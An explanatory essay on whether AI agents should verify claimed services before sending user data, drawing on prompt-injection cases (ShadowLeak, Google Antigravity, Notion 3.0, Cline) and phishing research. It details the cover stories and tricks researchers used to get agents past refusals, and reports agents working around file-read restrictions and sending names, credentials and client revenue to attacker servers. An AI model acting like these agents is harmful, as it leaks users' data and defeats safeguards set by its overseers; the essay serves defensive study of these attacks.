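# Should AI agents verify claimed services and endpoints before sending user data to them?

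## How an agent comes to send data to a service it has only read about

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. People use agents to book travel, answer customers, repair software and do office paperwork. Much of this work involves sending some of the user's data to others, such as a hotel, a payroll department or a tax office. Often the agent learns where to send the data only from a manual, email or web page it comes across during the task, which names a service, gives its address and lists what it needs. This information may be accurate and necessary for the task, or an attacker may have made it up. Checking before sending anything can protect the user's data, but every check takes time or effort, and some checks stop legitimate work.

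### Tools, and one stream of text

A language model by itself only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. A tool is a program that the model can call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how this works. The application's developer lists the available tools and describes what each one does. The model writes a message addressed to one of them, such as a search query for a mailbox tool. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes its next message, and the process repeats until it writes a final answer.

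The user's request, the developer's rules, a stranger's email and the text of a web page all reach the model "glued together" in one sequence, as Simon Willison (2025) puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The application labels each message with its origin, and developers train models to give weight to the labels, but nothing forces a model to respect them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a programmer can set up a database query so that the engine never executes a customer's entry as a command. A language model, which only predicts the next token, has no such partition between instructions and data. David C concludes that developers can make confusion between the two rarer and less harmful but may never rule it out.

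### How data leaves

An endpoint is a network address, usually a web address, at which a service accepts requests and data. An agent can send data to an endpoint by filling in a form, uploading a file or sending a message. It can also send data when it appears only to be reading a web page. To open the page, a browser transmits the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the part of the address after the site's name can hold almost any text, including a person's name or a card number. Servers commonly log requested addresses, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that whoever runs the server can then read the data in the log. The user may not notice, because an agent can also request an address in the background when it loads an image or previews a link.

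OpenAI counts a page request that contains sensitive data as a side effect, like sending an email or deleting a file. In one example from its specification, a user gives an agent their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. The agent finds a page that recommends an instant check at a URL with blanks for both numbers. OpenAI says the agent should keep looking for official guidance. If it fills in the blanks and opens the URL, it has already disclosed the social security number, whatever it does next. An agent that can open web pages can therefore send data even if the developer has removed its upload function.

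### An expense claim

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim for a two-day trip. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a hotel bill, two train tickets and a restaurant receipt. It then opens the expenses guide on the company's internal wiki. According to the guide, staff must first upload their receipts to a validation service at a given address. The service returns a reference number for each receipt, and the claim form rejects any entry without one. The employee's request did not mention the service, and the agent has never used it.

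This is a claimed service, meaning that the agent knows of it only because some text says that it exists and what it is for. In the example, the guide is accurate. The finance department hired an outside firm to catch duplicate receipts, and an agent that uploads the four files does what the employee wanted. But the agent would have had the same evidence if an intruder had added the paragraph to the wiki. The need for validation would then have been a cover story, an invented reason that makes a request for data look like a normal part of the task. Outside security researchers used a similar cover story in ShadowLeak, a test attack on ChatGPT that they reported to OpenAI in 2025.

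### Who made the claim, and what they can decide

AI companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. In its Model Spec, OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and gives no authority by default to tool outputs, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages. The company revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to this order. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's corresponding document for Claude, similarly ranks Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals that build on the model) and users. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the models in the company's products do not yet fully behave as specified.

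Applied to the expense claim, the two rankings come to roughly this:

| Who names the validation service | What that party can decide |
|---|---|
| The developer of the expense agent | Which services the agent uses for all its users, within the AI company's rules |
| The employee | Where the employee's own data goes, within the developer's limits and the employer's policy |
| A wiki page or an email | Nothing, unless the user or developer has delegated authority to it |
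| Another agent | As much as its own user or developer passed on, if it assigned the task; nothing, if it is reporting back |
| The model itself, by guessing | Nothing |

The row for pages and emails is less strict than it looks, because people commonly delegate authority to such texts, often without saying so. An employee who writes "follow the expenses guide" has given the guide some authority. OpenAI also accepts implied delegation. For example, a user who asks a coding agent for a new feature expects it to follow the project's README file, where programmers leave instructions for one another. This authority has limits. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user sends the agent to a company wiki for new security procedures, but an attacker has altered the page. When the agent finds an instruction there to switch off two-factor authentication, it should stop and ask.

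These rules leave a gap for claimed services because they govern commands, and a claim about a service need not contain one. "Receipts go to the validation service" is phrased as a fact. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information. An agent that treats the guide's sentence this way can still reason that the employee wants the claim filed, that filing requires validation, and that the receipts should therefore go to the address. The only instruction it has followed is the employee's, and ranking the sources of instructions doesn't establish whether the guide's statement is true.

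According to Anthropic, an agent that hands part of a job to a second agent acts as its operator or user, while whatever the second agent sends back counts only as information. If the second agent reports a service, that information is no more reliable than the page it came from, and the report may well omit which page that was.

The least obvious source of an unverified address is the model's own guesswork. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, so they had probably never existed. The two agents that carried out long, multi-step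 research did worse as a group (10.7%) than the eight models that ran a simple search (4.8%). These systems are now several generations old, the archive is incomplete, and the study tested cited pages, not upload addresses. Still, an agent that half-remembers how expense systems usually work could plausibly make up an upload address in the same way, without anyone having deceived it.

### Existence, identity and permission

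"Verifying" the validation service could mean checking whether it exists, who runs it, or whether the agent is allowed to send it these receipts. The answers come from different sources, and a reassuring answer to one question is little evidence about the others.

Existence is the easiest to test, but the agent learns the least about safety when the test succeeds. If nothing answers at the address, either the guide is out of date or the model made the address up. If something does answer, it could be the real service or one that an attacker set up. Even an address the model invented can become a working service. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes how models writing code invent domain names that nobody owns, and predicts that attackers will profit by finding such a name, registering it and waiting for software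 to connect.

 

It is harder to establish who is behind an address. It may belong to the firm that the finance department hired, or to a stranger who chose a similar name. The domain's owner and the person who reads the data can also be different people. Large hosting companies rent out space under their own well-known names, so an address may identify the hosting company but not the customer using the space.

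Permission to send data applies to specific data and a specific recipient. An agent cannot get it by looking up the service, because it has to come from the user, the developer or the rules of the organisation that owns the data. Even if the validation firm is genuine, it may be allowed to receive the hotel bill but not a doctor's letter in the same mailbox. OpenAI asks its models to judge the endpoint as well as the tool, and treats a request for information the task does not need as a warning sign, even when the tool is reputable.

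Agents get permission wrong even without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, in simulated workplaces with no hostile text. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often finished the job but opened records they did not need or disclosed information to people who should not have had it. Twelve simulated tasks cannot show how often this happens in real offices, but they do show that the fault can lie entirely in the third question, since a colleague or supplier can be real and still be the wrong recipient.

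### When the claim is an attack

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, a database attack, though David C distinguishes the two. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away sensitive information. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. Prompt injection and exfiltration often occur together, but an injection can also have an aim that involves no data transfer. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's model will approve it.

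A filter may not catch such text before the model reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the more developed attacks resemble ordinary deception, so the filter has to recognise a lie, often without the context it needs. In the expense guide, for example, the true sentence and the false one can have the same wording. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer caps the refunds because it expects some customers to mislead the worker.

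OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, borrowed from software security, to find where such limits belong. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the expense claim, the wiki page is a possible source and the upload tool is a sink, so the path between them needs guarding. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract data from ChatGPT fail because the model is trained to refuse. For the rest, it guards the sink with measures that include checking whether the exact web address was already public.

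A related method tracks the private data instead of the attacker's influence. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that software mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, and block any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination. The paper gives an example of a leak without an attacker. A user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and the report ends up containing passwords that the agent loaded while debugging, even though every step served the request. Marking would stop the receipts from going to an unapproved address, but somebody must still decide which addresses have permission to receive them.

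Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a coarser test that a user can apply without seeing any code. An agent is open to exfiltration if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The expense agent has all three, and its mailbox alone accounts for the first two, since it holds private letters and anyone can write to it. Willison recommends removing one of the three, and argues in later posts that external communication is generally the easiest to remove. That works well for an agent that summarises documents but badly for one that submits receipts, because its job is to send data. The designer of such an agent can at most restrict it to sending data to the right destinations.

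### Why refusing every unfamiliar service fails

Unfamiliarity is weak evidence of fraud, so an agent that refused every service it did not already know would turn away many legitimate ones. A company's internal systems seldom appear in the public text from which models learn, and a contractor hired last month cannot appear there. People write instructions for a job largely to tell readers things they do not know, including which service to use.

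*AgentDyn* (2026), a simulated environment for testing agents and their defences, embeds at least one helpful instruction in the steps of every user task. A defence that discards all instructions from outside the user's request would block the attacks but also fail the tasks. For the same reason, OpenAI advises agents to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction may be intended but could do serious harm.

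Refusal does not necessarily protect the data, either. If the agent declines to use the validation service and says only that it has never heard of it, the employee, who still wants the money back, will probably find the address in the same guide and upload the receipts by hand.

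## How invented services have persuaded agents

An agent that cannot refuse every unfamiliar service has to decide which claims to believe, and an attacker can write a claim to persuade it. In 2025, security researchers got commercial agents to send private data to three invented services: a compliance system, a code-visualization tool and a company's internal backend.

### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The user sets a topic, and the agent reads web pages and documents for five to 30 minutes before writing a report. It can also read the user's email if the user connects a Gmail account. In the tested scenario, a user asks for research on the day's emails about the process for a new employee. One email, from the human resources department, contains an employee's full name and home address, and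 another is from the attacker.

The attacker's email looks like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It also contains instructions for AI assistants, which an attacker can hide from human readers in tiny or white type. The instructions are to take the name and home address from the HR email and look the person up in a compliance system by opening a URL that contains both details. Deep Research opened the URL, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The user neither approved the request nor saw it. The employer's network monitoring could not have caught it either, because the request came from OpenAI's computers.

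Radware reached this version only after several failures. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address because it recognized the instruction as malicious. When the researchers reworded the instruction as something the user had asked for, the agent noticed the inconsistency and refused again.

Deep Research also flagged the address itself as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. This was reasonable, but a search could hardly have settled the matter, because an attacker's new address and a genuine internal system may both have no search results. The researchers got past this obstacle without giving the agent any better evidence. They told it which tool to use, blamed failed attempts on the internet connection and asked it to keep trying. In some runs, the agent then opened the address but left out the personal details.

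In the final version, the researchers had the agent encode the details before sending them and presented this as a security measure, although anyone can reverse the encoding. Radware thinks it worked because the software that carried out the request received what looked like a harmless string of characters instead of a name and address. That fits the results, but the researchers could observe only the agent's behaviour and some of its displayed reasoning, not the inner workings of OpenAI's system. They also concluded that convincing the model that the task was legitimate had been relatively easy, and that the hard part had been getting the agent to carry out a suspicious request.

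### What the cover story supplied

The finished email answered almost every objection that had stopped the earlier attempts. It repeatedly told the agent that it had full authorization to use outside addresses. Under OpenAI's rules, an email cannot grant that permission. But the user had asked the agent to check every source that might have information about the new employee, and an agent could interpret that broad request as permission to follow any links in the emails.

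The service also had an official-sounding name, and its web address included words for compliance and employee lookup. These words are poor evidence of identity, because whoever sets up an address chooses them, but they seem to have influenced the agent. According to a separate advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), the agent came to treat the request in its reasoning as part of an urgent HR compliance task.

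The email also tied the lookup to the user's request. The user wanted a report about a new employee, and the service would supposedly return the employee's profile, including a compliance status that the report had to mention. Opening the address therefore looked like another step in the research. OpenAI's advice to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task would not have helped, because the attacker had made the instruction look related.

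The email also pressured the agent to finish by setting a deadline and warning that the report would be deficient without the last step. An agent is supposed to complete what the user asked for, so the warning made a refusal look like poor work.

Finally, the email claimed that the employee's data was public, that the page had fixed contents and was safe to read, and that the encoding would keep the details secure. None of these assurances addressed the risk, which came from sending the employee's details in the request, not from reading the page. An agent could also have noticed two contradictions without contacting anyone. Public data doesn't need encoding to keep it secure, and a page with fixed contents can't look up a particular employee. A more careful attacker would avoid these contradictions.

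In the tests that the Radware advisory describes, a simple instruction with a plain address succeeded about half the time. Results improved considerably once the researchers added urgency and made the address resemble a compliance lookup. But the advisory reports the two changes together and does not quantify the improvement, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

### Two success rates

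Radware reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" for the version of the attack with encoding. OpenAI, which in March 2026 published part of an email from the attack, says its example worked 50% of the time with one user request. The figures come from different tests, and neither company says how many runs it made.

The two emails may not have been the same. OpenAI's excerpt matches the opening of the email Radware printed in full, but ends before the web address and encoding instructions. Radware also says several variants worked, and that it sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. The lower figure could therefore come from an earlier variant, or from a stricter test of the same email.

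The difference matters less to an attacker than it seems, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each email independently had a 50% chance of success, an attacker who sent five would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes reports of security flaws to companies. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. The advisory came out on 18 September.

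### Antigravity and the visualization tool

In ShadowLeak, the invented service asked only for a name and an address. Two months later, researchers used a similar story to obtain the keys to a cloud account. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes this attack on Antigravity, Google's code editor, where an agent running on Gemini writes and tests software. A programmer who wants to connect an application to a new Oracle payments feature gives the agent a guide from a blog. Halfway through, the guide contains a passage in one-point type about a tool that helps people visualize their code.

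*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a condensed version of the passage. The tool supposedly needed a short summary of the program, a few code samples and the user's Amazon cloud credentials, which would let it store the finished picture. The excuse is plausible because software that saves files to a cloud account does need credentials.

Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from reading the file that held the credentials. Gemini first tried the editor's normal file-reading tools, which failed, and then printed the file's contents with a terminal command. The reasoning PromptArmor recorded shows that Gemini devised this workaround itself. Once it had accepted that the tool needed the credentials, it treated the restriction as a technical problem to solve.

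As another safeguard, Antigravity's browser opens only the sites on an allowlist. But the default list included a public service where anyone can create a web address and see the requests sent to it. Programmers use the service to test their software, and in this demonstration the attacker used it to collect the credentials. The allowlist permitted every address on the service, including the attacker's.

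A human reviewer might have stopped the agent, but PromptArmor ran its test with the settings that Google recommended to new users, which let the agent decide when to ask for a review. PromptArmor did not report the attack to Google before publishing, because Antigravity already warned new users about exfiltration. According to Willison, Google listed exfiltration through the browser agent among the known issues it was working to fix. PromptArmor gives no success rate, so its report shows that the attack could work but not how often it did.

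### Notion and the internal backend

Notion is an application in which companies keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that can work through this material and search the web. Willison reports in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that Abi Raghuram published an attack on the agents the day after the release.

Raghuram prepared a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained white text on a white background. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) says this text resembled an internal work instruction. It told the agent to collect the names of the company's clients and the revenue from each, and to submit them to what it called an internal backend system. A user then uploaded the file and asked only for a summary. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, sent the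 data to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

The word "internal" provided much of the persuasion that took several paragraphs in ShadowLeak's email. A company that moves client data between its own systems discloses nothing to outsiders, so an agent that believes the label has little reason to check whether the recipient is allowed to have the data.

The agent sent the data through Notion's web search tool, which could fetch web addresses as well as run searches. Deep Research had searched for an unknown address as a precaution, but in Notion the search itself sent the data. An agent therefore has to remove any private details from an unfamiliar address before looking it up.

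The Decoder reports that by 22 September, Notion had improved its detection of hidden instructions and started requiring the user's approval before an agent opened a suspicious link or one the model had generated. Administrators could also turn off the agents' web access.

### One fact in each case

Each story depended on a statement that the agent could have compared with something outside the attacker's text.

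| Case | What the story claimed | What it asked for | What the agent could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | An HR compliance system would return the employee's profile | Name and home address | Whether the employer's HR department used this system |
| Antigravity | A tool would help the user visualize the code | Code samples and cloud credentials | What the receiving site does (it records requests) |
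| Notion 3.0 | The company's own backend needed the client data | Client names and revenue | Whether the company owned the domain |

The Antigravity check would have been the easiest, because the receiving site is a public service with a known purpose. Finding out who owns a domain can take more work. An agent with access only to a mailbox might have had to ask the user which systems the HR department had. But the agent did not have to judge the writer's honesty in any of the three cases.

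These cases were also easier than the expense claim, which cannot go ahead without the validation service. The users had asked for a research report, some program code and a summary. The agents could have produced all three without sending anything to the invented services, so the users would have lost nothing if the agents had refused to send data.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

The 2025 attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the reports names a real victim. *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, says only that the ShadowLeak flaw could have led to harm. The lack of known victims is only slightly reassuring, because the Radware advisory points out that the leak left the affected company with no clear traces to examine. A real theft of this kind might therefore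 have gone unnoticed.

In 2026 an invented tool played a part in the theft of credentials, but not user data, from Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's maintainers used an agent running on Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted report from late January. Its title mentioned a performance problem and said that the agent had to install a helper tool before continuing. The tool's name suggested that it came from Cline, and the download address contained the name of Cline's real project, but the code was in a copy of the project that an unknown person controlled.

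According to Bargury's reconstruction, the agent installed the tool, whose code tampered with stored files that Cline's nightly release process later reused. The release process then leaked the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. On 17 February someone used one of these credentials to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline withdrew the release the same day and found no evidence that user data had been exposed. Bargury believes the culprit was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point.

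The fake tool and the unauthorized release are both well documented, but the connection between them is less certain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the credential was stolen. If Bargury is right, the case also differs from the 2025 demonstrations because the agent did not send the credentials to the fake tool. It installed a program, which led to the theft, so a check on what the agent itself was sending would have come too late.

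The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw before the thief did, reported it to Cline on 1 January and followed up several times without getting an answer. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the project, where the thief probably found it. The maintainers fixed the flaw on 9 February, about half an hour after Khan published an account of it, but one of the stolen credentials still worked eight days later.

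A theft in May 2026 caused a clearer financial loss. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a message in Morse code to make the AI agents Grok and Bankrbot transfer cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The attacker disguised a command and did not need to invent a service or a story about where the money was going.

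Surveys of real attacks suggest that elaborate cover stories were still uncommon in early 2026. Google searched the public web for known kinds of prompt injection. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), which quotes the results, says that a small number of the injections tried to make an AI send data to someone. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration texts that researchers had published in 2025. But the search did not cover social media, and it could not find attacks that arrive in a private mailbox, as ShadowLeak's did.

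Attackers have since tried email. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes messages found by the security company Barracuda that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. One told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details among the user's priorities. Arntz reports these as attempts and mentions no confirmed losses.

Agents have also become harder to fool. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison reports on a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. None of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's newer models in Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison welcomed the result but doubted that the test covered cases where a software package's instructions call for a helper program that secretly uploads the user's data. The same month, Willison described how a website's invented sign-in procedure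 had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer.

*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud's own servers had answered some requests from AI agents with an error message describing an "analysis proxy" that needed information before the agent could continue. The requested information included the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and instructions. A developer who received the message checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain.

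Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages, called them a measure against automated abuse, and promised to stop sending such requests as prompts. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had supplied the information. An identity check would have confirmed Alibaba Cloud as the sender, but the agent would still have had no permission to hand over the data. The developer had a simpler reason to withhold it, since the original requests to Alibaba Cloud needed none of it.

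## What phishing research shows about cover stories

The reports on ShadowLeak, Antigravity and Notion each describe an attack that worked, but none isolates the part of the story that persuaded the agent. Phishing researchers have studied persuasion more systematically in people, by sending harmless fake emails to thousands of employees and students and counting how many were deceived. Their results suggest that more people fall for a message when it fits what they are already doing or expecting.

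### Why a fitting message deceives

In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began sending fake phishing emails to one of its own units, about 70 people whose work included orders and invoices. Over the first 12 exercises, the share of staff who clicked ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%. The click rates alone could not explain this variation, so Greene, Steves and colleagues surveyed the staff after each of three further exercises (*User Context*, 2018).

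A phishing email with an unpaid invoice from a made-up colleague drew the most clicks, with 15 of 73 people (20.5%) opening the attachment. A voicemail notice drew 11.6% and an order confirmation 9.1%. People who opened the invoice often handled payments, and their unit had recently had trouble with a real unpaid bill. They worried about the consequences of ignoring the email, while those who didn't open it worried about the consequences of doing so.

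The two groups also drew different conclusions from the same details. The sender's NIST address reassured many of those who clicked. Others wondered why a NIST colleague would send them an invoice, and several looked up the name in the staff directory and found nobody. Greene and colleagues conclude that people interpret an email in the context of their own work. If the story fits, they have little reason to make the check that would expose it. The evidence is thin because only ten people who opened the invoice answered the survey, and they were explaining a decision they had already made.

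Expectations matter outside the office too. Schneier on Security's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017) reprints the abstract of an experiment by Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth, who sent over 1,200 students a message from an invented person with a link to party pictures. When asked later why they had clicked, 34% mentioned curiosity and 27% said the message fitted their expectations.

Surveys cannot show that a cover story's fit caused people to click. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) came closer with an experiment at Indiana University. The researchers collected students' friendships from public social network pages and sent 487 students an email that seemed to come from a friend. Another 94 students got the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address. The link led to a site that asked for the student's university password, though the site's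 address plainly did not belong to the university.

In a 2005 phishing experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, 349 students (72%) entered a valid password when the message appeared to come from a friend, compared with 15 (16%) when it came from a stranger. The message was the same, so the apparent sender probably explains the difference. The stranger's message still worked fairly well, and the researchers suspect that the university email address helped. They tested only students, chosen partly for how much they revealed online, so the percentages may not apply to office workers today.

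After entering a password, victims saw a notice saying the server was overloaded and to try again later. Some came back and entered their password more than 80 times. Radware's researchers used a similar excuse on Deep Research.

Claimed authority can also persuade people. Jagatic and colleagues cite a test at the West Point military academy in which a fictitious colonel emailed 400 cadets a link about their grades, and 80% followed it. Following a link is a smaller step than handing over a password, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the 72%.

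### Premise alignment and the Phish Scale

A security manager who sees a high click rate needs to know whether the staff were careless or the phishing email was hard to detect. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposes a way to rate that difficulty. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the fuller version that NIST now offers to organisations.

The first part of the scale is a count of cues, which are visible features such as spelling mistakes, disguised links and threats. The second is premise alignment, which measures how closely the email's story matches the recipients' work and circumstances. Someone who knows the recipients scores each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, then adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth, which covers earlier training and warnings. The total can range from −8 to 32. Up to 10 is weak alignment, 11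 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

Suppose an intruder added the paragraph about a validation service to the expenses guide, and an employee read it while filing a claim. The scale is meant for emails, but its elements apply easily enough. These scores are only illustrative:

| Element | In the expenses guide | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | Staff do submit receipts with claims | 8 |
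| Is relevant to the reader's work | The employee is filing a claim now | 8 |
| Matches current events | The trip has just ended | 6 |
| Raises concern about not acting | The form rejects claims without a reference number | 6 |
| Has been the subject of training or warnings | A general course on phishing | −2 |
| **Premise alignment** | **Strong** | **26** |

A message with strong alignment and no more than eight cues counts as "very difficult" to detect. But the genuine paragraph would also score 26, because the scale measures how hard a fake would be to spot, not whether the message is fake. A good fit with the task is therefore weak evidence that a service is genuine, at least if an attacker could have known or guessed the task.

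Steves and colleagues applied the first version of the scale to seven NIST exercises. The three emails they rated very difficult had the highest click rates, at 49.3% for a safety notice that seemed to come from NIST's director, 43.8% for a warning about visits to restricted websites, and 20.5% for the invoice. The other four drew between 8.7% and 11.6%. The number of cues alone would have been a poor guide to click rates, since the website warning contained 14 cues and a Valentine's card with a click rate of only 11% contained 13.

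This is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because Steves and colleagues used the same click rates to decide how many cues counted as few, some or many. The audiences also differed. The three difficult emails went to the small finance and administration unit, and the Valentine's card went to nearly 5,000 people across NIST.

People who believe a cover story don't always hand over data. In one of the seven exercises, an email about compromised security tokens, the devices that generate login codes, persuaded 439 of about 5,000 staff to click. Only 107 of them then entered anything on the page that asked for their login details. Steves and colleagues think this request made the others suspicious again. Similarly, Radware found it fairly easy to get Deep Research to accept the cover story but harder to get it to send the data.

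### What training changed

Organisations commonly try to teach employees to spot these stories by sending simulated phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Large studies have found that this training does little good.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. A randomly chosen half saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password or enabling macros in an attachment, compared with 2,155 in the half that saw no training. Employees did not have to read the page, so the result does not rule out a benefit from compulsory training. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those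 who remembered the page said it made them feel safe.

A later trial at UC San Diego Health found a small benefit instead. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). The hospital system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page after clicking. Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

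The choice of email made a much larger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Ho and colleagues did not score the emails for premise alignment, so it is unclear how much of the gap it explains. Many employees who resisted the early emails clicked on a later one. About 10% of employees had clicked at least once by the end of the first month, and 56% had by the end of the eighth.

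In the newest of these studies, *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed existing records rather than running a randomised trial. The records covered 17 campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next about 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the rest. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

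In their main model, which gives the higher figure, the effect was 4.1 points if the two emails shared none of the persuasion tactics the researchers coded, such as authority and urgency, and 11.1 points if they used exactly the same ones. People were thus most likely to repeat the mistake when they met the same kind of story again. Lessons that combined an emotional or rule-of-thumb message with encouragement to report suspicious emails removed almost all of the effect.

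### Better judgement or more suspicion

Even if training had halved clicks, employees might not have become better at recognising phishing. Someone who never clicks avoids every fake but also misses every genuine request. In 2016, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis applied signal detection theory to phishing. This method for analysing decisions under uncertainty measures people's ability to tell real messages from fake ones separately from their general readiness to be suspicious.

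The method needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of phishing emails that a person identifies as phishing, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails that the person wrongly treats as phishing. The ability to tell them apart, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A person who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

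An employee who catches 80% of phishing emails and wrongly suspects 20% of genuine ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If, after a course, the employee catches 90% but wrongly suspects 35%, d′ is 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67. The employee has become more suspicious, but their ability to tell phishing from genuine emails has barely changed. If 10 of the next 1,000 emails are phishing, the employee will catch one more of them than before the course and raise about 150 more false alarms.

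The main results of the two randomised trials don't show whether training improved people's judgement or made them more cautious, because they count only what people did with fake emails. The 1.7-point improvement at UC San Diego Health could reflect either. Ho and colleagues describe a later study by Lain's group that points towards caution, because employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again.

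Warnings on individual emails raise the same problem. In the 15-month study, employees who saw no warnings performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in an equally large group that saw a short warning above each simulated email and 893 in another that saw a detailed one. The effect is large, but the company put the warnings only on its own simulated phishing. A real filter would sometimes flag genuine emails, and employees might then learn to ignore the warnings or start to distrust legitimate messages.

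Lain and colleagues collected some data on mistaken suspicion through a button that employees could use to report emails. Of 7,191 reports about emails that were not part of the exercise, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. These figures give the share of reports that were mistaken, but not the false-alarm rate, which also depends on how many genuine emails nobody reported.

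Tests of agents can have the same gap. An agent that refuses every unfamiliar service gets a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks. *AgentDyn* includes helpful instructions so that it can expose this kind of failure.

### OpenAI's comparison with staff, and an objection

OpenAI argues that developers should handle prompt injection much as companies handle social engineering, the manipulation of employees for fraud. Early injections could be as simple as a command to AI agents inserted in a Wikipedia article. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers added deception that works on people. OpenAI concludes that developers should assume some attempts will succeed and should limit the damage they can do.

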